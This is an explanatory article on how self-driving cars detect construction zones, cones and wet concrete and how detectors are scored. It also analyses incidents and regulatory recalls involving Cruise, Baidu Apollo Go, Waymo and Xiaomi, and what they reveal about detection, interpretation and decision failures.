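# How self-driving cars recognise construction hazards, warning signs and wet concrete, and how this is tested

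## How a self-driving car sees the road, and what roadworks change

Software controls a self-driving car's steering, acceleration and braking. The car's perception system, made up of sensors and learned software, turns raw measurements into a description of the road, its users and its hazards. Another program, the planner, uses that description to choose the car's path and speed. Engineers train the perception system on labelled recordings of earlier drives, so it works best on roads that resemble those recordings.

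A work zone is a stretch of road where construction or maintenance changes the normal layout or rules. It can put people, machines and unfinished ground where traffic ran the day before. Human drivers struggle there too. *SAGE* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software can pick a path through roadworks, cites federal figures of 850 deaths in US work-zone crashes in 2024, nearly 170 of them pedestrians and cyclists.

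### From sensor to steering

Suppose a crew has closed the right-hand lane of a street with two lanes in the same direction. They have put up a sign about the closure and a slanting row of cones to move traffic to the left. Behind the cones is a slab of concrete they poured an hour ago. A self-driving car approaches in the right lane.

Its cameras record colour and fine detail, such as the orange of the cones and the words on the sign, but they don't measure distance directly, so software has to estimate it. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and records the shape of the scene as a cloud of points. Small objects return few points. *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a highway work zone recorded by day, the average car returned 481 lidar points and the average barrier 89. Very reflective signs can also distort the point cloud around them, a fault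 that the American robotaxi company Waymo (2026) says its newest lidar should avoid. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance, speed and rough size of whatever reflects them, even through rain or fog. On this street, it is mainly useful for tracking the truck coming up in the left lane. The slab is harder for all three sensors, because fresh concrete is about as flat and empty as finished road, and its look changes with the water on it.

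Software then merges the three streams. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast module that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces a list of objects with their attributes. Each cone gets a box, a label and a position. The ground has no edges to draw a box around, so a network usually scores every pixel of the image instead. The network that Liu and colleagues trained sorts pixels into six roles: drivable surface, off-road ground, hard obstacles such as barriers, channelling devices such as cones, guidance, and a leftover class. If the network marks the wet slab as drivable because it is grey and level, the planner receives false information about its traversability, meaning whether a car can safely drive over it.

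Waymo adds a slower component, a vision-language model, which processes images and text together and can describe a scene. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the fast module breaks the scene into dozens of separate objects, while the vision-language model interprets it as a whole. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, where the car should turn round or take another route even if the lane beside the vehicle is physically clear. An empty lane with wet concrete in it poses much the same problem. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) acknowledges that such models are too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space to drive alone.

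Many driverless cars also carry a stored map. Waymo (2020) builds its maps by driving lidar-equipped cars down every street and recording lane lines, speed limits, signals and crossings. The software compares the map with live sensor data, and a mismatch can reveal a closure. On the example street, the map shows two open lanes but the sensors detect cones across one of them, so the software has to give the cones priority. The first vehicle to arrive has the harder task because its map does not yet show the roadworks. Once it has found the change, it can send the update to the rest of the fleet. *Navigating construction*, by the self-driving truck company Kodiak, describes a work zone already on the map as "just like regular driving", with some extra objects to track.

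The planner has boxes, ground labels and a map. The software predicts what the truck will do, generates possible paths and chooses whether to merge ahead of the truck, merge behind it or stop before the cones. Waymo separately checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. If the layout remains unclear, the car can contact remote assistance staff, who advise it or give it permission. Waymo (2024) describes a very similar case, in which the car sends a question about which lane an odd arrangement of cones is meant to close.

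According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks, which take in raw sensor data and put out steering commands without dividing the work into separate modules. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo dataset of difficult scenes, explain that separate modules are easier to inspect and debug, while an end-to-end network is simpler to scale and needs fewer human labels. Waymo argues that a pure end-to-end system is too opaque to be safe at its scale, though Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour its own head start. If a car drives into wet concrete, investigators can use a record of intermediate outputs to check whether the software found the cones, which they cannot tell from a steering command alone.

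### Detection, interpretation and decision failures

A **detection failure** occurs when the perception system does not register the hazard. On the example street, a parked van hides the sign and the first cones return too few lidar points to count as objects, so the car continues in the closed right lane.

In an **interpretation failure**, the system detects the hazard but misjudges its meaning or physical state. For example, the software may detect both the cones and the slab but label the slab as finished road, or misread the cones as closing the left lane.

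A **decision failure** comes later still, when the system has interpreted the closure well enough but the car acts wrongly, for instance because the planner gives more weight to keeping clear of the truck than to staying out of the closed lane.

Liu and colleagues measured a gap between interpretation and decision. They trained a vision-language model to state which side of the road the work zone occupied and then draw a path. When the model named a side, it was right 92.7% of the time, but 2.25% of its paths would have ended on the hazard side if a car had followed them directly.

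Real cars have shown the same pattern. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo reported that one of its empty cars detected flood water on a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed. This was a decision failure, or close to one, because the software registered the hazard but the car did not stop. Waymo called the water "potentially untraversable", so doubt about its depth may have played a part.

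Other cases are harder to classify. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its cars had entered closed freeway lanes because the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first explanation is a decision failure, but the second could be either of the other two kinds. The distinction matters because each kind of failure needs a different fix. Training on more pictures of cones will help a system that misses them, but not a planner that has the cones in its data and gives them lower priority than a truck.

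### Why work zones are hard

Ordinary driving software can rely on lanes running between painted lines, signs staying in place and traffic flowing in the expected direction. Xie and colleagues observe that work zones disrupt all of these patterns. Crews leave old markings in place or paint new ones over them, and the colour of temporary markings varies between countries. Kodiak describes a stretch where dots, perhaps the remains of earlier lane lines, ran down the middle of the open lane and were confusing for both people and trucks. *WZPlanner* (2026) identifies further difficulties in shifted entry and exit ramps, and in workers and machines standing in or beside the path of traffic.

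Roadworks also change the rules a car must follow. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024), a collection of labelled work-zone images from 18 US cities, shows a worker holding a paddle that reads STOP. After a truck passes, the worker turns the paddle over to SLOW. A detector that reports only "worker" and "sign" gives the same output for both, although the car must wait at STOP and may go at SLOW.

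A work zone starts at the first warning sign or flashing light, which may stand well before the first cone, according to *Part 6B Temporary Traffic Control Elements*, a chapter of the US federal manual on traffic signs and devices. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) reports that most detection systems judge one frame at a time and do not track whether the car is approaching the zone, entering it, passing through or leaving. Detecting the cones correctly is therefore not enough for the planner to determine when to slow down.

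Engineers also cannot teach the software a standard layout. Ghosh and colleagues write that no two work zones are alike, because the objects in them vary with the type of work, its stage and the place, and their arrangement does not follow the lanes and pavements underneath. Even barriers look different from one city to the next.

More training examples would help, but they are scarce. nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, contains only 19 sequences with work zones. Xu and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for unusual and difficult scenes. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total, and human reviewers cut that to about 0.03%. Construction was only one of the eleven categories in the search. The figure excludes easy roadworks, which are surely more common, but training examples are most needed for the difficult ones.

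### Where the system may drive, and who is driving

An automated system is designed to drive only on certain roads, at certain speeds, and in certain weather and other conditions, which together make up its operational design domain. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind most of this vocabulary, gives the example of a freeway system whose domain requires good lane markings and no construction. In another example, a driverless car meets unannounced roadworks inside its domain and needs a remote worker to supply a new path. The developer therefore chooses whether the domain includes roadworks. A developer can also narrow the domain in response to a problem. After the flood incident, Waymo barred its cars from conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads while it worked on a lasting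 fix.

An out-of-distribution input is a scene or object that differs from what the model was trained on. It can still fall within the car's design domain, the conditions developers specify in advance for the car to drive in, because the training data may not cover all of those conditions. For example, a car may be permitted to drive through a coned-off lane that looks like nothing in its training set.

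Who is responsible for noticing a hazard depends on the level of driving automation, which SAE International ranks from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, called driver assistance, a person must supervise the system throughout and step in when it errs. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), SAE's one-page chart for the public, states that you are driving even if your feet are off the pedals. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must take over when it asks. At Levels 4 and 5 nobody in the car has to be ready to take over, though a Level 4 system, unlike a Level 5 one, keeps to a limited domain. Waymo's robotaxis are driverless in this sense. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that the company is trying to develop into full autonomy, according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*.

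When a supervising driver brakes at the cones, the car's failure may never reach a public record. In a driverless car, the same failure can end with the wheels in wet concrete and a photograph in the news. A simple count of incidents would therefore make driverless cars look worse than driver-assisted ones, even if their software were equally good.

### How researchers score the software

To score a detector, researchers compare the boxes it draws with boxes people have drawn. They measure the match by intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. If a cone's true box is 40 pixels wide and 80 high, and the software draws a box of the same size 10 pixels to the right, the shared area is 2,400 square pixels and the combined area is 4,000, which gives 0.6. This counts as a correct detection if the test's threshold is 0.5, but not if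 it is 0.75.

The software also gives each box a confidence score, and engineers must choose the threshold above which a box counts as a detection. Suppose ten cones are in view. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector finds six of them and raises no false alarms. At 0.3 it finds nine, but it also labels six other things as cones, such as a bollard or an orange jacket. Recall, the share of real cones found, rises from 60% to 90%, while precision, the share of detections that are correct, falls from 100% to 60%. The car may drive into a closure if the threshold is too high, or brake for a jacket if it is too low. When Ghosh and colleagues searched video for work zones, they set the threshold at 0.25, accepted many false alarms, and picked out the useful images by hand.

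Average precision (AP) sums up this trade-off in a score from 0 to 100 by averaging precision over the whole range of recall. Ghosh and colleagues report AP50 and AP75, which require overlaps of 0.5 and 0.75, while plain AP averages over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. For three-dimensional boxes, Xie and colleagues instead judge whether a detection is correct by the distance between the centres of the boxes, so scores from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

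Predicted paths are measured by displacement error, the distance between the path the software predicts and a reference path, usually the one a human driver took. If d₁, d₂, …, dₙ are the distances at successive points, the average displacement error (ADE) is (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n and the final displacement error (FDE) is dₙ. A path that strays from the reference by 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5 metres at four points has an ADE of 1 metre and an FDE of 2.5 metres. Some studies measure these errors in metres and others in image pixels. The same error on the road covers fewer pixels the farther it is from the camera.

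Xu and colleagues object that displacement error assumes one right answer. On the example street, a car could merge ahead of the truck or behind it, and if the human driver went ahead, a safe path behind it may score badly. A path that stays within half a metre of the human driver's, but on the wrong side, may score well and still put a wheel in the concrete. Xu and colleagues asked expert raters to grade three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, and they score software by how closely its path matches the ones the raters preferred.

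## Incident reports from streets: wet concrete, an open pit, chains and barriers

Detection scores and displacement errors measure how software performs on recordings that researchers selected. An incident report describes a car that got into trouble on a real street and tries to work out why. It may come from a passer-by, a firefighter, a company press office or a regulator, who all know different things. A witness can see where the cones stood and where the car went, but only the company can check whether its software detected the cones.

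### Wet concrete on Golden Gate Avenue

On 15 August 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, drove into fresh concrete in San Francisco. City workers were paving Golden Gate Avenue between Fillmore and Steiner Streets. *Cruise AV Robotaxi Gets Stuck In Wet Concrete In San Francisco* (Mihalascu, 2023) reports that the car went only a short distance before its front wheels sank and it got stuck. It had no passengers. The local news site SFGATE published the story first, with an account from Paul Harvey, a resident who had photographed the car. Cruise confirmed that it had retrieved the car, according to Gizmodo's *Self-Driving Car in San Francisco Gets Stuck in Wet Concrete*.

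Rachel Gordon, a spokeswoman for the city's Department of Public Works, said that cones closed off the section of road and workers with flags stood at both ends, according to Autoblog's *Autonomous Cruise taxi drives through road construction site into freshly poured concrete* (2023). Her department is responsible for the streets and had its own reasons to describe the site as well marked, but Cruise's short public statement did not contradict her. If she was right, the car had passed two kinds of warning before it reached the wet concrete.

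Cruise wrote, "One of our AVs drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete." It said it had recovered the car and was in touch with the city, but it gave no explanation. The word "stopped" is ambiguous, since the software may have braked or the wheels may have got stuck.

Harvey told SFGATE that the car took the slab for a road because it could not tell that the concrete was fresh. His explanation spread, and Business Insider's *A driverless car in San Francisco drove right into wet concrete* (2023) put a version of it in its headline, with the word "seemingly". It is plausible because a fresh slab looks much like a finished road to a car's sensors. But Harvey was guessing from the pavement, and his guess explains only the last few metres, since a human driver who could not tell wet concrete from dry would still have stopped for the cones and the person with the flag.

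A failure of detection, interpretation or decision-making could have led the car to drive past the cones and flag workers, and any of the three would have put it in the wet concrete. Training the software to recognise wet concrete might have stopped the car at the edge of the slab, but the car would still have been inside a closed work site, among the workers.

Internet Info Agency (2026) describes online videos of driverless delivery vehicles in China, some of which drove into active construction zones and got stuck in wet cement. Viral videos are weak evidence of how these incidents happened, but they suggest that the problem is not limited to Cruise's software.

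### Caution tape and fallen wires

On the night of 21 March 2023, a storm brought down overhead wires belonging to Muni, San Francisco's transit system. ABC7 News reported that two Cruise cars drove through yellow caution tape near Leavenworth and Clay Streets and over the fallen lines. The city's firefighters saw the cars drive past the warnings.

The fullest account comes from a Fire Department report that the local news site Mission Local obtained. Wire caught on the cars' roof equipment, and the cars kept rolling until the tension held them. In the San Francisco Chronicle's version, which Slashdot's *Driverless Taxis are Causing More 'Disruptions', San Francisco Officials Complain* summarises, only one car caught a wire. It dragged the wire up the rest of the block and stopped only after going through a second set of tape and sandwich boards, the folding signs that crews stand on the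 road. Cruise employees then had to back the car up half a block by hand to slacken the wire. The transit agency had already cut the power, so nobody was electrocuted.

The firefighter who wrote the report called it imperative that the cars learn to recognise a road closed with tape and sandwich boards, and observed that the car "did not recognize when it hit the heavy wire". The report is good evidence of what the car did, because it comes from a trained observer at the scene, but "recognize" is an inference. If the software had detected the tape and classed it as harmless litter, the car would have looked the same from outside. The half-block of dragging does show that contact with a heavy wire did not make the car stop promptly, whatever the cameras had registered beforehand.

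Cruise said some of its cars "briefly entered areas with downed trees or power lines" after the storm. It said that some drove out on their own and that it sent teams to remove others. Cruise did not disclose how many cars were involved, according to ABC7 News.

In the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a presentation on 7 August 2023 to the state commission that regulates robotaxi services, officials asked for "Better perception of caution tape, cones & wires". The car drove into the concrete eight days later. The request shows that the city knew of a pattern before that accident, but by asking for better "perception", officials assumed that the cars were failing to recognise these objects.

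### The pit in Chongqing

On 6 August 2025, an Apollo Go robotaxi carrying a woman fell into a construction pit in Chongqing, in south-western China. Apollo Go is the ride service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Workers had dug up the road for municipal works, and the pit was three metres deep, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Bystanders lowered a wooden ladder, and the passenger climbed out unhurt.

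A local shop owner told a Chinese newspaper that the site had barriers and warning signs. In *Baidu robotaxi falls into construction pit in China, raising safety concerns*, a Reuters report, Mo, Le and Goh (2025) confirmed the location of the circulating videos but had no information on how the car ended up in the pit. Menon, in *Autonomous Baidu taxi plunges into construction pit, sparks safety debate in China*, says the footage shows the car at the bottom of what appeared to be a fenced-off trench. Bystanders filmed the footage after the fall, so it does not show where the fences stood beforehand.

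The Standard adds that it was unclear whether the car struck a barrier as it entered. Knowing this would narrow down the possible causes considerably. If the car pushed through a barrier, the software either failed to detect a large solid object or detected it and drove into it anyway. If there was a gap, the software may have detected every barrier and treated the gap as the way through.

In either case it also had to misjudge the ground. A pit should be easier than wet concrete to tell from road, because lidar measures shape and a pit has a different shape. From a distance, however, a laser beam at a shallow angle to the road passes over the hole, so the pit shows up mainly as a patch with no points. Software that treats those missing points as a gap in the data, rather than as a sign of a hole, could still choose a path across.

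Baidu did not immediately respond to Mo and colleagues. In The Standard's report, the company called safety its "top priority" and said its fleet had driven more than 100 million kilometres without a "liability accident". That claim depends on who was legally at fault, and it does not explain how this car got past the barricades. Staff at Baidu's base in the same district can take control of a car over a 5G link, using a steering wheel and pedals. The Standard does not report whether any of them was connected to this car. If one was, human error or a poor connection could also have been a cause.

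No finding on the cause of the fall in Chongqing seems to have become public since. When at least 100 Apollo Go cars stalled in Wuhan in 2026, Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* mentioned the fall but gave no reason for it.

### Chains and gates

Waymo described the series of similar collisions covered by its May 2025 recall in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), a form that the manufacturer fills in and NHTSA, the US regulator, publishes. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 13 May 2024 after reports of Waymo cars hitting stationary and "semi-stationary" objects. Ten days later it cited seven collisions with chains or gates, which occurred between 4 December 2022 and 25 April 2024. Over the following months Waymo supplied details of nine more, which occurred between 28 February and 11 December 2024. None of the sixteen collisions injured anyone.

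At least one of Waymo's nine collisions, on 28 February 2024, happened during the period covered by the regulator's list but is not on it. The regulator may not have known about that collision, or may have classed it differently. Either way, its first count was incomplete, even though US companies must report many crashes of automated cars.

Waymo attributed the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how its software "responded to the detection". The first phrase could cover a chain that the software registered too late, or an interpretation failure in which the software found the two posts but took the space between them for an opening. The second phrase describes a decision failure. The form has a separate field for the cause, where Waymo entered "NR" ("not reported"). Waymo gave a similar pair of alternatives in its later filing on closed freeway lanes.

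Chains and gates probably cause different errors. A chain is thin and hangs across an otherwise open path, so it may return too few lidar points to count as an object. Most gates are much bigger, so the software is more likely to detect one but misjudge whether it stands across the car's path or beside it, or whether it is about to open. The sixteen collisions involved a mixture of such objects and may well have more than one cause, which would make Waymo's "or" accurate, but nobody outside the company can tell without a breakdown by object.

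Waymo said it had already identified these barriers as a weakness and was working on updates when the inquiry began. It released the final fix on 7 November 2024 and had installed it in every car by 26 December. The last collision happened during this rollout, on 11 December. Waymo did not report which software version that car was running, so it is unclear whether the fix failed to prevent this collision. Waymo wrote that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but it gave no before-and-after figures.

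In May 2025, months after the repair, Waymo recalled the older software on 1,212 cars to meet its reporting duties. All of the cars already had the new version. The form puts the share of cars with the defect at 100%, which means that all of them had run the old software, not that all of them would have hit a chain.

The filing is much better evidence of a recurring problem than the reports from San Francisco and Chongqing, but it is worse evidence about any single event because it gives no street, speed or lighting for any of the sixteen collisions.

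### A supervised car at a highway diversion

Three university students died on the night of 29 March 2025 when a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China. Roadworks had closed part of the road, and barriers diverted traffic into the opposite lane. The car was running Navigate on Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that steers and controls speed on highways while a person supervises. Xiaomi published a log of the drive, which Zhu sets out in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*.

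| Time | Event in Xiaomi's log |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Navigate on Autopilot comes on; speed 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Alert for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead; the car starts to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, steers 22.06 degrees left, brake pedal at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Steering 1.06 degrees right, brake pedal at 38% |
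| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits the barrier, at an estimated 97 km/h |
| 22:44:28 | Automatic emergency call starts |

Based on these times, the obstacle warning came between two and four seconds before the impact. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) gives three seconds at most. A car at 116 km/h covers about 32 metres a second, so the barrier was between 55 and 130 metres ahead when the warning sounded. TechNode cites an average human response time of 2.3 seconds to an urgent alert, and Chinese government guidelines that suggest at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver taking back control. At that speed, a car travels about 320 metres in ten seconds. This driver took over about a second after the warning, faster than the average, but the car slowed by only 19 km/h before it hit the concrete.

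The software detected the obstacle, but either the detection or the response came too late for anyone to use the warning. The log does not show which, because it starts with the alert rather than the first camera image in which the barrier was visible. This version of the SU7 had no lidar, which TechNode notes has a longer range than cameras and radar and is more precise in low light.

The car's second layer of protection, automatic emergency braking, did not help either. Xiaomi said the system could brake for a stationary vehicle at night at speeds of up to 120 km/h, but that it did not react to cones, barriers or guardrails. To limit the risk of braking for harmless objects, Xiaomi had accepted that the system would miss these, although they are the objects a car is most likely to meet at a highway work zone.

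The crash is not directly comparable with the others, mainly because Navigate on Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which requires a supervising driver. Lew (2025), in *Xiaomi shares fall after reports of deadly SU7 car crash*, reports that the car had issued alerts because the driver apparently was not holding the wheel. The driver steered and braked in the last seconds, so the published log does not show what the software would have done alone. The driverless cars in San Francisco and Chongqing had no one on board responsible for correcting them. Speed also affects how severe a crash is. The same mistake at 30 km/h might have caused only minor damage, so the three deaths do not show that Xiaomi's software was worse than Baidu's.

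The log is also Xiaomi's own account. The car's owner, whose fiancée was one of the victims, was sceptical of the company's statement. According to Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*, Xiaomi gave its system logs and driving data to the authorities on 31 March, and the city of Tongling set up an investigation team, which could check the company's timings against the raw data.

In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s for a software update. According to OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025), a machine-written summary, the highway assistant might not adequately "recognize or respond to extreme scenarios". Like Waymo's filing on chains and gates, this wording leaves it unclear whether the problem was in perception or response, and it is too broad to explain any particular crash.

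### What case reports can and cannot establish

A single case can show that a failure is possible. The August 2023 case showed that cones and flag workers do not always stop a Cruise car from entering a site. Case reports also record the order of events, which test engineers can recreate on a closed track. An engineer testing a car's response to caution tape might well end the test once the car broke through it. The Fire Department's report gives a reason to continue and check whether the car detects that it is dragging something.

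Incident reports are a poor guide to how often failures happen, because an incident is recorded only if someone reports it. Mission Local collected about 15 Fire Department reports of Waymo and Cruise cars getting in the way, most of them from the preceding few months, and could not tell whether incidents had become more common or were just being reported more often. "I believe there are many more incidents that are not being reported," one firefighter said. News coverage has the opposite bias, because a robotaxi that drives into wet concrete is more likely to make headlines than a delivery driver who does the same. Sometimes the main public account is a passenger's, as in ABC11's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), about a ride on a freeway.

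San Francisco tried to get a fuller record. SFCTA's *Autonomous Vehicle Update* (2023), a presentation by the county's transportation authority, lists intrusions into work zones and taped-off areas among the types of incident. In SFCTA's *Application for Rehearing* (2023), city agencies objected that the state had let Cruise expand without any limit on area, hours or fleet size, and without requiring it to report data on the many incidents in which its cars had interfered with city traffic. With such data the city could have counted incidents, but to calculate a rate it would also have needed the number of work zones the cars had passed through without trouble, which case reports never include.

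The cause usually stays unknown because the evidence, though it exists, belongs to the company. For the car on Golden Gate Avenue, three records would have largely established the cause: the list of objects the software had detected as the car approached the cones, the label it gave the slab, and the paths the planner considered and rejected.

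## Recall filings and orders on freeway work zones

Waymo had access to records of this kind when its robotaxis began driving into closed freeway lanes in 2026. It left them out of its recall filings, but it had to tell NHTSA what had happened and what it would change. The June and November filings list 24 cases in which robotaxis entered freeway closures. They also cover a repair and the months after it, so outsiders can examine whether the repair kept working.

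### How a software recall works

In a software recall, the manufacturer sends new code to the cars, whereas a traditional recall requires owners to take their cars to a dealer, who replaces a faulty part. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it has no customers to notify or dealers to involve. Its cars can also stay on the road during a software recall, and Waymo kept serving riders on surface streets throughout both of its freeway recalls.

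Waymo wrote the freeway defect filing itself, as it had for the chains and gates recall, and submitted it to NHTSA on 12 June 2026. The agency replied five days later with a letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). In the letter, NHTSA summarises the problem, asks Waymo to check the summary against its own records and adds no findings about the cause. It also reminds Waymo that the recall requires eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones. These reports give the number of repaired vehicles but involve no test of whether the repair works.

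Recall filings can change after publication. In the version that NHTSA dates to 17 June, Waymo said little more about the remedy than that it would "enhance" its cars' performance around freeway construction zones. The company did not list the individual changes until it filed an amended version on 2 July. NHTSA can insist on such detail. After Waymo's flood recall, it told the company to file an amended report because the first one had not described a remedy.

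### From Phoenix to the Bay Area

Waymo opened freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past a ramp-closure sign in Phoenix and into a freeway construction zone planned by road authorities. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the six events the next day. It restricted freeway driving until the company introduced "operational mitigations" meant to make the cars more aware of closures and better at responding to them. Waymo did not describe these measures further. The word "operational" suggests changes to routes, maps or staffing more than to the driving software.

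On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones and into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The committee met the next day and again restricted freeway driving, until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes. SFist (2026) reported on 22 May that the pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. According to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, Waymo said publicly that it wanted to improve its cars' performance in construction zones but did not yet give details of the incidents. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later.

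The recall covered 3,871 cars, although the filing lists only thirteen entries into closed lanes. Waymo included every car with its fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver, because all of them ran software with the same defect. Shared software may also explain why the thirteen entries fell on only three dates. A cone layout that misleads one car may well mislead others running the same software, so several entries on one day don't necessarily mean the cones were badly placed.

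Waymo did not report whether the seven cars met the same closure, or whether human drivers made the same mistake there. If it was a single closure, the first car's entry did not keep the other six out, even though Waymo's cars can share map updates. The thirteen entries would then cover only a handful of layouts and provide much less evidence about the software than thirteen separate tests would.

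### A passenger's account

Elliot Slade, a San Francisco resident, was riding home with his fiancée in a Waymo on Highway 101 in May. According to ABC7 Los Angeles, the car reached a construction zone about five minutes into the journey and first tried to merge into other lanes. "There were signs. There were lights. There were cones," Slade said. The car then went through the cones and "sped up straight away". A highway patrol car chased it, and someone shouted at the Waymo to stop. The car eventually left the construction zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Slade thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

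Slade was frightened during the ride and gave his account about a month later, so it is better evidence of the order of events than of the car's speed. His account matches the filing on the month, the region and the cones. He may well have been in one of the seven cars from 18 May, but ABC7 Los Angeles does not give the exact date of his ride.

His testimony adds two details that Waymo omitted. The attempt to merge suggests that something prompted the software to leave its lane before the cones, though it may only have been following its route. The acceleration suggests that the software did not treat the area as a construction zone once the car was inside. A closed lane has no traffic, so a planner that mistakes it for an ordinary lane would probably speed up.

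### Which kind of failure?

Waymo said its cars entered construction zones in the Bay Area because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zones. In Phoenix, it said, the cars "did not recognize" the ramp-closure signs. That rules out a pure decision failure, but the software may have either missed the signs or detected them without working out that they closed the ramp the car was about to take. More pictures of signs in the training data would help with the first problem, while the second requires the software to connect a sign with a particular piece of road.

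The Bay Area cars passed between cones, and neither Waymo nor the press reported that they hit any. The software may have detected each cone as an obstacle to steer around without recognising the row as a boundary, which would be an interpretation failure. The evidence for this is weak because freeway cones can stand far enough apart for a car to pass between them without detecting either one.

A decision failure is also plausible. A car in the open lane could detect the cones and identify the next lane as closed, but still enter it to avoid a truck drifting towards the car. The closed lane would be the emptiest space in view, and the workers farther along would not yet be visible, so a planner that mainly tries to avoid other vehicles could choose it. Slade's account could fit this sequence up to the cones. After that, a planner that had registered the work zone should have slowed the car,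 so the acceleration suggests a recognition failure. The same car may therefore have had both failures within a few seconds, which Waymo's "and/or" allows for.

Waymo left the cause field on the form blank, so the list of repairs is the best public clue to what its engineers found. They would have had little reason to change the software's priorities if every car had missed the cones, so at least some cars probably detected them.

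### What Waymo changed

In the amended filing, published by NHTSA, Waymo listed four software changes and two operational changes. The last column of the table shows whether each change can help if the car's perception system misses the construction zone.

| Change | Failure it addresses | Can it help if the car misses the zone? |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | Detection and interpretation failures | This change is meant to prevent the miss |
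| More weight on construction zones relative to other freeway hazards | Decision failures | No |
| Lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone | None directly, but it makes an entry less dangerous | No |
| Better response to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone | Interpretation or decision failures after entry | No |
| Operational changes to identify planned construction zones and reduce entries | Detection and interpretation failures, through advance warning | Yes |
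| More remote assistance for a car that has entered | Any of the three, after the event | Only if staff or another system notice the entry |

Three of the four software changes take effect only after the car recognises, or at least suspects, a construction zone. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will not give the closure more weight, slow down for it or respond differently to police inside it. Advance information about planned work is the only change that clearly works without the car's sensors, and it does not cover closures that nobody has entered in a database.

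The car reduces its speed when it detects that it "may" be in a construction zone. This should catch more real zones, but the car will also slow down more often where there is no construction, which can be dangerous in fast traffic. The new priorities also involve a trade-off because a car that is more reluctant to cross a line of cones has less room to avoid a truck. Waymo did not report how it weighed the risks in either case.

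### The return to freeways and the November incidents

Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June and had it on every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. According to the filing, its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Press reports give later dates. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July, and on 29 July *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described it as just starting. The filing and the press reports could both be right if Waymo brought the service back in stages, starting with a few cars or without paying passengers. Waymo added freeway rides in Austin in September.

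On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280 in the city. In a traffic break, police cars hold back all the lanes behind them, often by weaving from side to side, to clear the road ahead. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

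The software probably detected the patrol cars, because it tried to pass them. It seems to have treated them as slow traffic when they were in effect a moving road closure. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco made a similar point in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), saying that automated vehicles in general can identify everything on the road but "many times" cannot understand context. The incident provides little evidence about the June repair, because Waymo had improved its cars' response to emergency vehicles for cases where the car suspects a construction zone, and none of the reports mentions a construction zone at the traffic break.

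Also on 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, to reduce their exposure to closed lanes. It counted eight entries into closed freeway lanes from 1 October to that date. On 9 November, three more cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones, bringing the total to eleven. These details come from Waymo's November filing, as reported by Reuters in Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a machine translation into French.

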